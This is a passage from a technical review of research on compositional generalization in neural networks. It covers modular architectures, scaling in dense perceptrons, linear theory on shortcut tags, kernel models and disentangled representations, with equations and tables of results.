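The problem remains without a router, and Jarvis and colleagues also treat it mathematically. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) gave each of two small recurrent modules its own handwritten digit. The correct answer was one digit or the other, depending on whether the two had the same parity. The task strongly favored specialization, because each module could recognize its own digit and send the other module a single bit, the digit's parity.

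Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules. They measured how separate the wiring was with a standard quantity from network science, Q, which for this design is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between modules are removed. Each module had 25 neurons, so there were 625 possible connections in each direction. A Q of 0.4, which counts as very modular, corresponds to about 69 of these (p = 1/9). A single connection in each direction gives a Q of 0.498.

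They then tested what the modules had learned in three ways. They trained a small extra network to identify each digit from one module's activity, switched off one module and measured the loss of accuracy, and checked whether a module's activity changed with the digit it was not supposed to handle. All three tests showed that the modules specialized only weakly even above Q = 0.4, and that specialization rose steeply only when almost no connections were left. Accuracy improved with more connections, so ordinary training, which rewards accuracy, did not encourage the modules to specialize.

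When both modules received both digits, they specialized mainly if each was too small to recognize two digits alone. They specialized less when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one then reveals a good deal about the other. Specialization also changed while the network was processing a single input. Modules with many connections between them lost much of their specialization as soon as they began to communicate, and they kept losing it when the images were noisy. If the effect of limited capacity carries over to larger systems, modules with more capacity than they need will specialize less, and designers usually give networks spare capacity. However, Béna and Goodman used very small networks and did not test new combinations. They also cite earlier findings that networks with specialized parts do not always recombine them.

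*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which modules (groups of neurons) compete for each input and only a few are active at a time. Accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network, and the modules' activity came to follow the classes of the inputs. Forcing connections to cluster inside each module reduced accuracy and did not give the modules meaningful roles. The competition covered only a few layers in a controlled setting, and a module that responds to one class of image may not be reusable in new combinations.

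*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) did test new combinations. Its network, SyncNet, has six modules that process different regions of an image and one that processes the question and produces the answer. The modules exchange messages through a shared channel. Each module has a phase, a direction in an abstract space that changes during the computation. The strength of a message is the cosine of the angle between the sender's phase and the receiver's, so the message arrives in full if the phases match, at half strength if they are 60 degrees apart and not at all at 90 degrees. The design is based on a disputed hypothesis in neuroscience that groups of neurons exchange information better when their rhythms are aligned.

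Willems and colleagues tested models on SQOOP, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether one character in a picture stands in a given spatial relation to another. There are 36 characters and four relations. The experimenter decides how many different partners each character has in training and tests on the remaining pairs. With one partner each, the network trains on 36 of the 1,260 ordered pairs. Every model they trained was nearly perfect on familiar pairs. On new pairs, where guessing gives 50%, SyncNet reached 72.9% with one partner per character, 81.1% with two and 96.3% with four. It led the next best model by 5.1, 3.9 and 5.9 percentage points respectively. With eight or more partners, the better models were about equal.

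To find what caused the lead, Willems and colleagues changed one element at a time and retrained with one partner per character. The table gives accuracy on new pairs, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Version of the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Full SyncNet | 72.9% ± 2.1 |
| Direct attention between modules, without phases | 72.5% ± 4.4 |
| Phases computed afresh from each module's content | 70.2% ± 1.5 |
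| All modules share one set of recurrent weights | 67.0% ± 4.6 |
| No built-in tendency for modules to claim their own regions | 50.0% ± 0.1 |

Synchrony was not essential, since a network that routes messages by their content did about as well. Giving each module its own weights seems to explain some of the advantage, but the version with shared weights also had fewer parameters, and results varied a good deal between runs. The tendency of modules to specialize in different regions of the image had by far the largest effect. Without it, none of the five runs did better than chance on new pairs. The network learned which regions each module handled, but its designers built in the mechanism for dividing up the image.

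Willems and colleagues also swapped the regions among the trained network's modules. Accuracy on new pairs fell to chance, so the modules had specialized, but the experiment does not show what any of them computes. They may have become used to particular regions of the picture rather than to the characters and relations that make up a SQOOP question. On Sort-of-CLEVR, a test of reasoning about several objects at once, SyncNet did worse than the best models without such modules, with 78.9% against 87.6% on questions about three objects, so its restricted communication also had a drawback.

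## The case that large ordinary networks recombine parts without built-in modules

SyncNet's lead on the SQOOP questions disappeared once each character had eight or more partners in training, so varied training data may partly replace built-in modules. Redhardt and colleagues go further, arguing that a monolithic network learns to recombine parts if it is large enough and trains on enough combinations, provided that those combinations cover the task well.

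### The hyperteacher

Their main evidence comes from the toy problem in which parts are grids of weights. They call the system that produces the correct answers a hyperteacher. It holds M grids, Θ₁ to Θ_M, and a list z of M numbers selects the grids for a task and sets their strength. For an input x, the correct answer is

y = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + … + z_MΘ_Mx)

At most K of the numbers in z are nonzero. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and Ω is another grid, shared by all tasks. If the nonzero numbers in z are 0.5 in position 1, 1.0 in position 4 and 0.7 in position 9, the small network for that task has the weights 0.5Θ₁ + Θ₄ + 0.7Θ₉.

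The input, hidden layer and output each have 16 numbers, so a grid has 256 weights. With its 16 offsets, a part has 272 numbers, and a hyperteacher with 16 parts has 4,608, including Ω. The network that has to imitate it is a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of fully connected layers, with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. It has about 3.2 million parameters, roughly 700 times as many as the hyperteacher.

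The hyperteacher is one example of what Redhardt and colleagues call a compositional task family. In such a family, different choices of z must give different functions, and the length of the shortest program that builds a task from its parts must grow less than exponentially with K. The second condition excludes families in which every combination has its own arbitrary answer, because the program would have to list all the combinations. Training on some of those combinations would reveal nothing about the rest. The researchers repeated their experiments on a second family, from Schug and colleagues, in which the parts are preferences and the network has to choose the best actions in a grid world for a given mix of preferences.

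### More combinations and larger networks

Redhardt and colleagues varied the number of parts, the number of parts per task and the share of tasks they held out, which ranged from 12.5% to 99% in the main experiment. The perceptron did better on held-out tasks whenever it trained on more tasks, whether because the task family was larger or because they held out a smaller share.

The number of training tasks the perceptron needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. If it had grown as fast, adding training tasks would have helped little. The researchers counted how many training tasks it took to reach an R² above 0.95 on held-out tasks, in families of 10 to 25 parts with four, five or six parts per task. With exactly four parts per task, going from 10 to 25 parts raises the number of combinations from 210 to 12,650, a factor of 60. The square of the number of parts, which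 the researchers plot for comparison, rises from 100 to 625.

Slower growth matters because it makes blending harder. If the number of training tasks needed grew as M², a held-out task would have about 11 training tasks that share three of its four parts in the family with 10 parts, but about four in the family with 25. A network that still succeeds with so few close neighbours is probably doing something closer to storing the parts. Redhardt and colleagues conclude that the number of training tasks needed grows less than exponentially, but their evidence is narrower than that general claim. The number of parts per task stays fixed along each of their curves, so the total number of possible tasks itself grows only as a power of M.

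Given enough training tasks, adding neurons or layers also improved scores on held-out combinations, even though larger networks can memorize more easily. More training tasks still helped when the researchers replaced the hyperteacher's small network with a deeper one, which made the problem noticeably harder.

They then asked whether the result depends on how they describe the task to the network. Three of their six descriptions are simple: the list z itself, z after a fixed random rotation, and a sentence that names the modules to use. The other three hide the parts. One passes z through an invertible neural network, which scrambles it without losing information. Another cuts the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and rearranges them, so with ten intervals the strengths 0.7 and 0.8 might become 0.2 and 0.9. The last contains only example inputs with their correct answers.

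The table gives R² values for 16 parts with up to three per task. The last two columns show how well a linear decoder, which takes weighted sums of its inputs, predicts z from the description and from the perceptron's third hidden layer.

| Description of the task | Held-out combinations | z decoded from the description | z decoded from the third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| z itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
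| z after a rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Sentence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| z scrambled by an invertible network | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| z with shuffled intervals | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Examples only | 0.97 | −0.23 | 0.90 |

The 0.97 score with examples only is the most impressive, since the network has to work out from a few answers which grids are in use and how strongly. Results were lower in the grid world, with 92% accuracy for the three simple descriptions, 82% for the scrambled one and 84% for the shuffled one. The researchers could not test examples there because the input would have been too large.

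### Missing, separate and rare parts

The perceptron did worse on held-out tasks when the combinations in its training set lacked compositional support or connected support. Schug and colleagues had shown with hypernetworks that disconnected training data can leave the parts ambiguous, as in the four-part example with swapped weights. Redhardt and colleagues extend the argument to networks of any kind.

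The perceptron performed well despite unequal frequencies when every training task contained at least one of a few popular parts. Its scores dropped noticeably when a few unpopular parts appeared in only about one training task each. The researchers' explanation is that memorizing a part seen only a fixed number of times adds a small, fixed burden. A network that had already learned the other two grids could work out the third from that single task, but the perceptron apparently didn't use this information. In practice, a perceptron therefore needs both connected support and enough appearances of each part that memorizing its combinations is no longer the easy option.

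### Why storing the parts is cheaper

A monolithic network would have no reason to store parts if that took more capacity than storing answers. Redhardt and colleagues prove that it takes much less. A perceptron can match a hyperteacher to within an error ε with a number of neurons of the order of 1/√ε + M. They construct the network by hand:

1. The first layer computes the combined grid, z₁Θ₁ + … + z_MΘ_M. Each entry is a weighted sum of the numbers in z, which a layer of neurons can compute directly, so the layer's weights are the hyperteacher's grids.
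2. The next layers multiply the entries of the combined grid by the input numbers. Neurons of this kind cannot multiply two inputs directly, but ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, so it is enough to compute squares. They can approximate a square with a chain of short straight lines.
3. The last layers add up the products and apply ReLU and Ω.

The term 1/√ε comes from approximating x² with straight lines. If the lines meet the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the error is largest halfway between two of these points. At 0.25, for example, the line gives 0.065 and the true square is 0.0625, an error of 0.0025. Doubling the number of lines cuts the error to a quarter, so the number of lines needed for an error of ε grows as 1/√ε.

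The combined grid has 256 entries for any number of parts M, so the amount of computation in the multiplication doesn't depend on M. Only the first step grows, from 4,096 connections for 16 parts to 8,192 for 32. The first version of the paper, *Scale leads to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), proved a looser bound on the order of M/ε² neurons. The later title adds "can", which makes the claim more cautious.

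A network that memorizes needs separate capacity for every combination of parts. If each task uses three parts, doubling the number of available parts from 16 to 32 multiplies the number of combinations by about nine. If each task uses half of the available parts, the same doubling raises the number of combinations from 12,870 to about 601 million. Redhardt and colleagues are referring to this second case when they describe exponential growth, which requires the number of parts per task to rise as well. With three parts per task, the capacity needed to memorize grows roughly as the cube of the number of available parts. Storing the parts still takes less capacity eventually, but the saving is smaller.

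The construction also changes what the disagreement over modules is about, because the perceptron in the proof does contain a decomposition. It keeps each part's grid in its own set of connections. No designer imposed this division, but the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Redhardt and colleagues say the conditions under which gradient descent is guaranteed to find them are an open question. They suggest that implicit bias leads training to these weights, because networks trained by gradient descent often settle on simple solutions, and storing the parts is the simpler solution.

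Limited capacity cannot fully explain why the perceptron recombines parts. Storing the three grids separately for each of the 560 combinations of three would take 560 × 816 = 456,960 numbers, about a seventh of the perceptron's parameter count. The perceptron could, at least in principle, have memorized every combination, so something in the training must have favoured recombining parts. Schug and colleagues have a theorem about when modular networks recover the parts, but Redhardt and colleagues have no counterpart for perceptrons.

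In contrast, Do and colleagues found that wider networks were less likely to reach a compositional solution, meaning one in which the first layer has a distinct direction for each basic function of the task. They trained many small perceptrons from random weights. The share that reached such a solution was highest at a width of six neurons, the smallest their theory allows for the task, and fell steadily in wider networks. Their chart is based on ten runs per setting, and they mark it as provisional. Redhardt and colleagues measured accuracy on new combinations instead, and a wide network may do well on that without a distinct first-layer direction for each function.

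### Reading the parts from the hidden layers

The last two columns of the results table give some idea of how the successful perceptrons work internally. When the description is a set of examples, a linear decoder recovers nothing useful about z from the description itself (R² = −0.23), but it recovers most of z from the third hidden layer (R² = 0.90). The network has turned the examples into a code from which weighted sums can recover the parts.

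Redhardt and colleagues prove a weaker version of this. If a network answers correctly 99% of the time and any two tasks agree on fewer than 80% of inputs, then some decoder can recover z from the description with a probability of at least 90%. The network receives information about the task only through its description, so it would answer identically for two tasks with the same description. If it were right on at least 90% of inputs for each, the two tasks would agree on at least 80% of inputs, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem doesn't cover hidden layers or require the decoder to be linear, so only experiments support the stronger pattern.

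In those experiments, the researchers trained perceptrons on families of eight parts, with three to seven per task, and held out different shares of the tasks. A straight line relating the decoder's score to the score on held-out tasks accounted for 94% to 100% of the variation. Across different model sizes, it accounted for 84% to 93%, depending on the description. Some perceptrons failed even though they had received z itself, a perfectly disentangled representation, and these had lost it by the deeper layers.

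This correlation is partly a result of the method. The researchers fitted the decoder on training tasks and scored it on held-out tasks, so both scores depend on whether the network treats new combinations the way it treats familiar ones. A linear code may make recombination possible, or it may only accompany it. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) uses a related measure, homomorphism error, which compares the internal code of a compound expression with the codes of its parts. Its experiments are also small and synthetic, and how the measure behaves in large pretrained models is still an open question.

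Redhardt and colleagues looked for the same link in four image generators: FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They wrote 27 kinds of prompt, each combining items from several lists, such as an animal with some food for eyes and a piece of clothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that can interpret pictures, named the elements of each image, and an image counted as a success only if all of them matched the prompt. The researchers then tested whether the decoder could identify the same elements from the generator's hidden activity. They avoided layers that the text feeds into directly, where the decoder could have identified the elements from the prompt itself.

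Kinds of prompt with more readable elements also had higher success rates. The decoder's score accounted for 49% of the variation between kinds of prompt in FLUX.1-dev, 50% in Stable Diffusion XL, 66% in version 3.0 and 76% in version 3.5. This link is clear but weaker than in the perceptrons. Some kinds of prompt are harder than others, and the order of difficulty was similar in all four generators, so difficulty could lower both scores without one causing the other. The experiment also doesn't test scaling, since it uses the generators as they are.

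### Other tests of the claim

Evidence from image recognition supports the emphasis on coverage. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of concept combinations in training. More diverse training data improved results on new combinations, but more data alone did not. As coverage increased, the models formed internal codes in which the contributions of separate concepts add up, much like the linear codes in the perceptrons. Two widely used pretrained models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance but far from perfectly.

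The benefit of larger models is harder to reproduce. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), several ordinary convolutional networks scored about 95% to 97% on unseen combinations. These networks apply the same small filters across an image and have no modules for the task's parts. Larger versions did no better. ResNet-18, with 18 layers, reached 94.95%, while ResNet-152, with 152 layers, reached 90.01%. A plain perceptron scored only 13.67%, but it also scored only 27.78% in training, so it never learned the task.

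*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result on puzzles in which a network has to apply a sequence of transformations, such as a rotation and then a shift, to objects on a grid. In one setting, the training data included each transformation alone and in some pairs, and the test used new pairs. Four types of transformer, each with about a million parameters, got between 16.5% and 81.0% of the grids exactly right on familiar sequences, but none got more than 0.1% right on new pairs. Larger models, longer training and more samples did not substantially improve the results. One common error was to apply a transformation from training, such as a shift to the right, when the instructions called for a shift upwards.

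This counts against the idea that size alone is enough. It is weaker evidence against the full claim, because Redhardt and colleagues expect the gains to come from distinct combinations, and more samples need not include more of them. The best of the four networks also failed on nearly a fifth of the familiar sequences.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, that many apparent successes come from the design of the test. They trained transformers on sequences of functions such as sorting and filtering, where different sequences can have the same overall effect. When they removed these duplicates, models trained only on final answers fell to near zero on new sequences. The objection doesn't apply directly to the hyperteacher, since the first condition of a compositional task family rules out duplicates.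 The difference in results may instead come from how the parts combine. The hyperteacher's grids are added together in one step, but in a sequence each function works on the output of the one before, so a network that sees only the final answer has to infer the intermediate steps.

### What architecture still contributes

Redhardt and colleagues concede that architecture affects data efficiency. On the hyperteacher, their four-layer transformer needed fewer distinct training tasks than the perceptron to pass an R² of 0.95. Neither network has modules that match the parts, so the comparison doesn't show how many fewer tasks a hypernetwork with 16 stored grids would need.

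Redhardt and colleagues also measure data differently from Boopathy and colleagues, whose theorems count training examples. They draw new inputs throughout training and count only the distinct tasks, so a perceptron that succeeds after training on a small share of the combinations may still need a very large number of examples of each. Their results show that a plain network can find a solution that recombines parts, but not how many fewer examples a well-matched modular network could need. Covering the right combinations is also a practical problem, because the researchers could control coverage in data whose parts they had invented, but nobody knows what the parts are in most real data.

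## How exactly modules must match the parts of the task

Designers who build modules into a network also need to know the parts of the task, and they may draw the boundaries slightly wrong. Jarvis and colleagues calculate the effect of such a mistake in networks simple enough to have an exact formula for every stage of training. In their setting, the modules must match the parts exactly.

### Shared features and private tags

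In their example, an agent has to walk to one of eight objects, which differ in size (large or small), shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The input gives each feature as 1 or −1. It also contains eight position numbers, one per object, and only the target object's number is on. Each position number is a tag that identifies one object and carries no information about the others.

The output also has this mixture. Some outputs are turns to the left or right, each copying one of the three features, and eight more stand for memorized behaviours, one per object. Jarvis and colleagues call the features and turns compositional, and the tags and memorized behaviours non-compositional. The general version has n features and 2ⁿ objects. The data may contain several copies of the tags, and a number r sets the strength of each tag's signal.

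A network can compute the turns from an object's features or look them up by the object's tag. Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but only the first helps with a new object, whose tag was never on in training.

Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalization as finding a lower-rank part of a larger problem and learning it separately. Rank is the number of independent directions in a set of data, and a linear network needs about as many independent examples as the rank of its problem. The full problem has rank 8 because each tag is a direction of its own, so the network has to see all eight objects. The features and turns alone have rank 3, so the network needs only about three independent examples to learn them.

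Every object has an opposite that differs in all three features. The opposite adds no information, because it is the same list of numbers with the signs reversed. Three objects are enough if no two of them are opposites. There are four opposite pairs, and a suitable set takes one object from each of three pairs, so 4 × 8 = 32 of the 56 possible sets (57%) work. Four objects fail only if they form two complete pairs, which happens in 6 of 70 sets, so the other 64 (91%) work. Any five objects are enough. With ten features, ten well-chosen examples out of 1,024 would be enough for the features, but the tags would still need all 1,024.

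### What a dense network learns

The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so it computes ŷ = W₂W₁x. Jarvis and colleagues split the product W₂W₁ into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength π grows during training according to

π(t) = π* / (1 − (1 − π*/π₀)·e^(−2λt/τ))

Here π₀ is the tiny strength at the start, π* is the final strength, τ depends on the learning rate, and λ measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the training data. π grows slowly while it is close to zero, then quickly, and then levels off. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so the network learns the strongest correlations first.

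The paper plots one dataset with three features, a single turn, three copies of the tags in the input, one set of memorized behaviours and r = 1. The paper's formulas give the following modes for this dataset.

| λ | Inputs that the mode uses | Outputs that it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | the feature behind the turn, and the tags | the turn and the memorized behaviours |
| 0.41 | the other two features, and the tags | the memorized behaviours |
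| 0.22 | the tags | the memorized behaviours |

The only mode that affects the turn also uses the tags, so a dense network, in which all hidden units serve all inputs and outputs, learns to rely partly on the tags to produce the turn. After training on all eight objects, the network gets 8/11 of the turn from the feature and 3/11 from the tags. Gradient descent from tiny starting weights ends at the smallest weights that fit the data, and spreading the turn across several inputs takes smaller weights than relying on one. Jarvis and colleagues prove that some reliance on the tags remains for every dataset of this kind. Four other learning rules reached the same solution in different amounts of time.

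### Dividing the outputs, then the inputs

A designer could use one module for the turns and another for the memorized behaviours, and give both the whole input. One benefit is that the modes for the two kinds of output separate, so the network can learn the turns without learning any memorized behaviour.

The turns still depend on the tags. The formulas for this divided network lead to the same final shares as before, 8/11 and 3/11, so dividing the outputs of a linear network changes the course of learning but not its end result. The benefit is also lost if even one set of memorized behaviours ends up in the module for the turns, because that module then behaves like a dense network again.

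The third design also divides the inputs, with one module connecting the features to the turns and another connecting the tags to the memorized behaviours. The module for the turns now solves a rank-3 problem using only the features, so its solution is fully systematic. Module networks for visual questions aim for this kind of division.

Simulations of networks with 50 hidden neurons, trained on three of the eight objects, agree with the proofs. A network whose data contained only features and turns did well on the other five objects. When Jarvis and colleagues added tags to the input, the network failed on those five objects, even when it had to output only the turns.

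### How much the tags matter

By this definition, a network is unsystematic if the tags influence the turns at all. The rule about smallest weights makes it possible to calculate the size of that influence.

Suppose a turn copies the size feature, the input has one copy of the tags, and the p training objects are balanced, so that size, shape and colour are uncorrelated. The network learns to get a fraction p/(p + r²) of the turn from size and the rest from the tags. For a new object, only the fraction from size remains, because the weights of its tag have barely moved from zero.

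A large red square, a large blue circle, a small blue square and a small red circle form a balanced set. After training on these four objects with r = 1, the network's turns for the other four are in the right direction but only 0.8 times the correct size. With r = 2, the value used in the simulations, the fraction is 0.5. A module without tags would produce turns of the correct size. If the agent only has to choose between left and right, all of these answers are correct. In a larger problem with r = 1, training on a hundred balanced examples would raise the fraction to 0.99.

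A dense network can therefore be very nearly systematic without contradicting the theorem, but it is far from systematic when there are few examples and the tags are strong.

### Three handwritten digits

Jarvis and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network on Compositional MNIST, in which each picture stacks three handwritten digits to make a number between 0 and 999. The network has to identify each digit separately (three choices among ten) and also the whole number (one choice among 1,000). Only the answer for the separate digits can transfer to new numbers.

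One study compared a dense convolutional network with a split one, which has two parallel sets of convolutional layers, one for each type of answer, with half as many filters in each set. Over ten runs, the split network's error on the separate digits fell close to zero in both training and testing. The dense network's error on the digits could not settle in training until its error on whole numbers was low. On test pictures, the dense network did as well as the split network at first but far worse by the end. As expected, neither network could name new whole numbers.

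This design divides only the outputs, which made no difference to the final solution in the linear theory. In a nonlinear network, the hidden layers have to learn features, and those that help to memorize whole numbers apparently interfere with reading single digits. So a division that is insufficient in the theory was good enough in practice, at least as measured by test error. The effect may be larger here than elsewhere, because the researchers multiplied the whole-number labels by 10, which gives them up to a hundred times the weight in a squared error, though they report consistent results for a wide range of factors.

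How widely the severe conclusion applies depends mostly on the tags. In the theory, every example's input includes tags that the network can use as a shortcut. Without them, a dense linear network could only compute the turns from the features. Real pictures have no such list of tags, but they often contain details that serve the same purpose. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to detect red. If many of the red things in its training pictures are Ferraris, the module may learn to look for features of cars, which would make it unreliable at detecting a red ball. This seems a fair description of a common problem, although the proofs don't show how often it arises or how bad it gets.

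### Inputs that are already separated

The dense network in the example received size, shape and colour as three separate numbers, an advantage few networks have. Such a representation is disentangled, meaning that each factor of the data has its own dimensions, and a change in one factor changes only those dimensions. Researchers have put a lot of work into training networks to produce disentangled representations, partly in the hope that the networks would then generalize easily to new combinations.

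Evidence is mixed on whether disentangled codes, which separate the factors of the data, generalize better to new combinations. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022) tested codes directly on new combinations instead of scoring how well they separated the factors. According to Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, that study found that even well-disentangled codes did not guarantee better results. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) reports that Montero and colleagues found models that separated the factors very well but still failed on new combinations when the factors interacted. However, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* cites studies in which disentangled codes helped in specific settings.

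Lippl and Stachenfeld offer an explanation for the disagreement. They study kernel models, which, like the networks in the theorems of Boopathy and colleagues, have fixed features. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. They regard this assumption as the best case for generalizing to new combinations.

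Their main theorem limits what such a model can do. During training, it can assign a value to each component and another to each combination, which lets it fit any training set. For a new pair it has no value for the combination, so its answer is the sum of the two component values:

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

For inputs with three or more components, it can also add values for any smaller combinations that occurred in training.

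Some tasks are impossible under this rule. Suppose that A and B belong to one group, D and E belong to another, and the model should answer 1 for two items from the same group and −1 otherwise. If the pairs (A,B), (D,E), (A,E) and (D,B) are all new, the answers for (A,B) and (D,E) should add up to 2, and those for (A,E) and (D,B) to −2. But both sums contain the same four component values, so they must be equal, whatever other pairs the model was trained on.

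### Two ways to fail on a solvable task

Adding two numbers fits the rule, and the model can still get it wrong. Suppose the components stand for the values −4 to 4, which makes 81 pairs, and the model trains on every pair in which at least one component belongs to a chosen set of p values, such as 0 alone or −1, 0 and 1. If the average of the chosen values is zero, the model's answer to a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

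m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S measures how strongly the features represent each component by itself. Its maximum is 0.5, when the features contain nothing specific to the pair.

| Chosen values, p | Training pairs | m when S = 0.4 | m when S = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 81 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 45 of 81 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 65 of 81 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

With S = 0.4 and p = 1, the model answers 3 + 4 with about 4.7. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. As in the linear network with tags, features specific to one pair produce part of the answer in training but don't help with a new pair. Here the designer supplied no tags, but the network's own nonlinear features respond to whole pairs. Depth makes the leak worse in networks with random weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in extremely deep ReLU networks of this kind, only the response to the full combination remains,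 so the model becomes a lookup table.

A shortcut in the training data can do more damage. In another task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the right category. Each feature has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The hardest test uses the cases in which feature 1 points to category 2 and feature 2 to category 1, all of which are left out of training. In the remaining data, the right answer is category 1 in two thirds of the cases where feature 1 counts and category 2 in two thirds of those where feature 2 counts. A model can therefore guess the category from the context alone and memorize the exceptions, but that guess is always wrong on the held-out cases. The kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the test, depending on details such as depth and the type of nonlinearity. This sensitivity to small design choices may help explain why studies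 of disentangled codes disagree.

Ordinary deep networks showed the same patterns. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and two other types of image network on pairs of photographs. On new pairs, the networks' sums were too small by a roughly constant factor. As the formula predicts, the sums shrank further when the digits were placed closer together, which made the features more specific to pairs, and grew when there were more training pairs. On the hardest context test, the networks did worse than chance. However, the theory doesn't predict the size of these effects, and it leaves out the changes in features that usually happen during training.

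### How later layers mix the factors again

Liang and colleagues followed such changes through the layers of a network that receives x and y coordinates in completely separate units and should output an image with one blurred dot at that position. The training positions formed a square ring around a region held out for testing, so every x and every y occurred in training but many pairs did not.

For positions in the hole, the networks drew several dots instead of one. Each picture was roughly a blend of training images with the right x and training images with the right y. This resembles the sum in the kernel theory, but a sum cannot be correct here, because a dot is the product of a vertical and a horizontal stripe and appears only where they cross. Measurements after each layer showed that the coordinates started out independent and became increasingly mixed towards the output, with strong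 distortion around the hole.

Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One changes the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y gets its own grid of weights, the same size as the image, and adds two penalties to keep these grids simple. With the penalties, the grids turned into stripes, and the network could place dots correctly in an unfamiliar region, even in a corner. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones.

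The other remedy changes only the data. The network trains on images of single stripes, one for each x and each y, plus a small number of dots. With dots alone, the number of training images needed for 90% accuracy in position grew as the cube of the image's width, N. With stripes added, about 2N stripes and 7N dots were enough.

Both remedies keep x and y apart until each is in the form of the output, so they come close to the complete division of Jarvis and colleagues. The stripes keep them apart without built-in modules, but using stripes requires knowing the factors and being able to produce images of each one alone. The task is also very small, and Liang and colleagues do not claim that their remedies apply everywhere.

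In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that separated codes are necessary under certain conditions. They consider a fixed image code and a linear classifier trained on it, with k concepts that are each present or absent. Whichever permitted training set is used, the classifier must be right on all 2ᵏ combinations and give the same probabilities. The permitted sets could be, for example, all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, or all sets made up of a starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in one concept. The code must then be a sum of one component per concept, and the directions for different concepts must be perpendicular. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is an idealization, and they found only part of this structure in widely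 used models such as CLIP and DINO. Their theorem concerns the code that the classifier uses, at the end of the network, whereas Liang and colleagues separated the factors at the start.

### Why large perceptrons did better

Redhardt and colleagues' large perceptrons were also dense, and they generalized well to new combinations. This does not contradict the proof about dense networks, because the two studies make different assumptions.

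| | Jarvis and colleagues | Redhardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | linear, one hidden layer | nonlinear, up to several hidden layers |
| Shortcut in the input | a tag for every example | no separate tag |
| Answers to memorize | one behaviour per example | none |
| Training data | three of eight examples in the simulations | up to thousands of tasks, with new inputs throughout |
| Test of success | no influence of the tags on the turns | accuracy on held-out tasks |

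Whether a network counts as generalizing can depend on the test of success. The linear network that trained on four balanced objects with r = 1 gave 0.8 of the right answer on the other four. Its R² is therefore 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, which would pass the 0.95 threshold that Redhardt and colleagues use, but the network fails the definition of Jarvis and colleagues. With r = 2, its R² would be 0.75, and it would fail both tests.

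A larger training set also reduces both the network's reliance on tags and the memorization leak in the kernel theory. The perceptrons receive fresh inputs throughout training, so memorizing individual inputs would help them little, although they could still memorize tasks. Their lower scores with rare parts also suggest that the amount of data matters.

The difference between the tasks is harder to set aside. Jarvis and colleagues deliberately include arbitrary answers, which the task families of Redhardt and colleagues leave out. Real data usually contain both rule-based and arbitrary answers, such as regular and irregular verbs. A direct test would add a tag to the description of every hyperteacher task, require some memorized outputs, and then increase the number of tasks and the size of the perceptron. If the scores on new combinations still approached 1, tags would be a problem mainly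 for small training sets. If the scores levelled off below 1, a large dense network would need some way to keep the two kinds of answer apart.

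## How much structure has to be supplied by hand

A designer who divides a network into modules usually supplies other information, such as a program for each question, the word that controls each module, or a list of the modules to switch on. This information may matter more than the modules. For example, Mittal and colleagues found that modules did best when the experimenter assigned them to the rules. Other researchers have varied what the designer supplies, which gives a rough idea of what each piece contributes.

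### Answering a question with a program of modules

Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks in 2016 for answering questions about pictures. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, use the example "Is the green object left of '2'?" A neural module network answers it in five steps:

1. An image encoder, made of convolutional layers, turns the picture into a grid of features.
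2. One module receives the grid and the word "green". Ideally, it marks where the green object is.
3. Another module receives the same grid and "2", and marks where the digit is.
4. A third module receives both results and "left of", and compares the positions.
5. A classifier turns the result into yes or no.

The program, or layout, is the plan that connects the modules. Changing "red" to "green" in "Is the red object above '7'?" leaves the layout the same. In training, the network receives feedback only on the final answer, so nothing directly teaches a module to find green things. If a module learns to do so, it is because the layout uses it for that step whenever a question mentions green.

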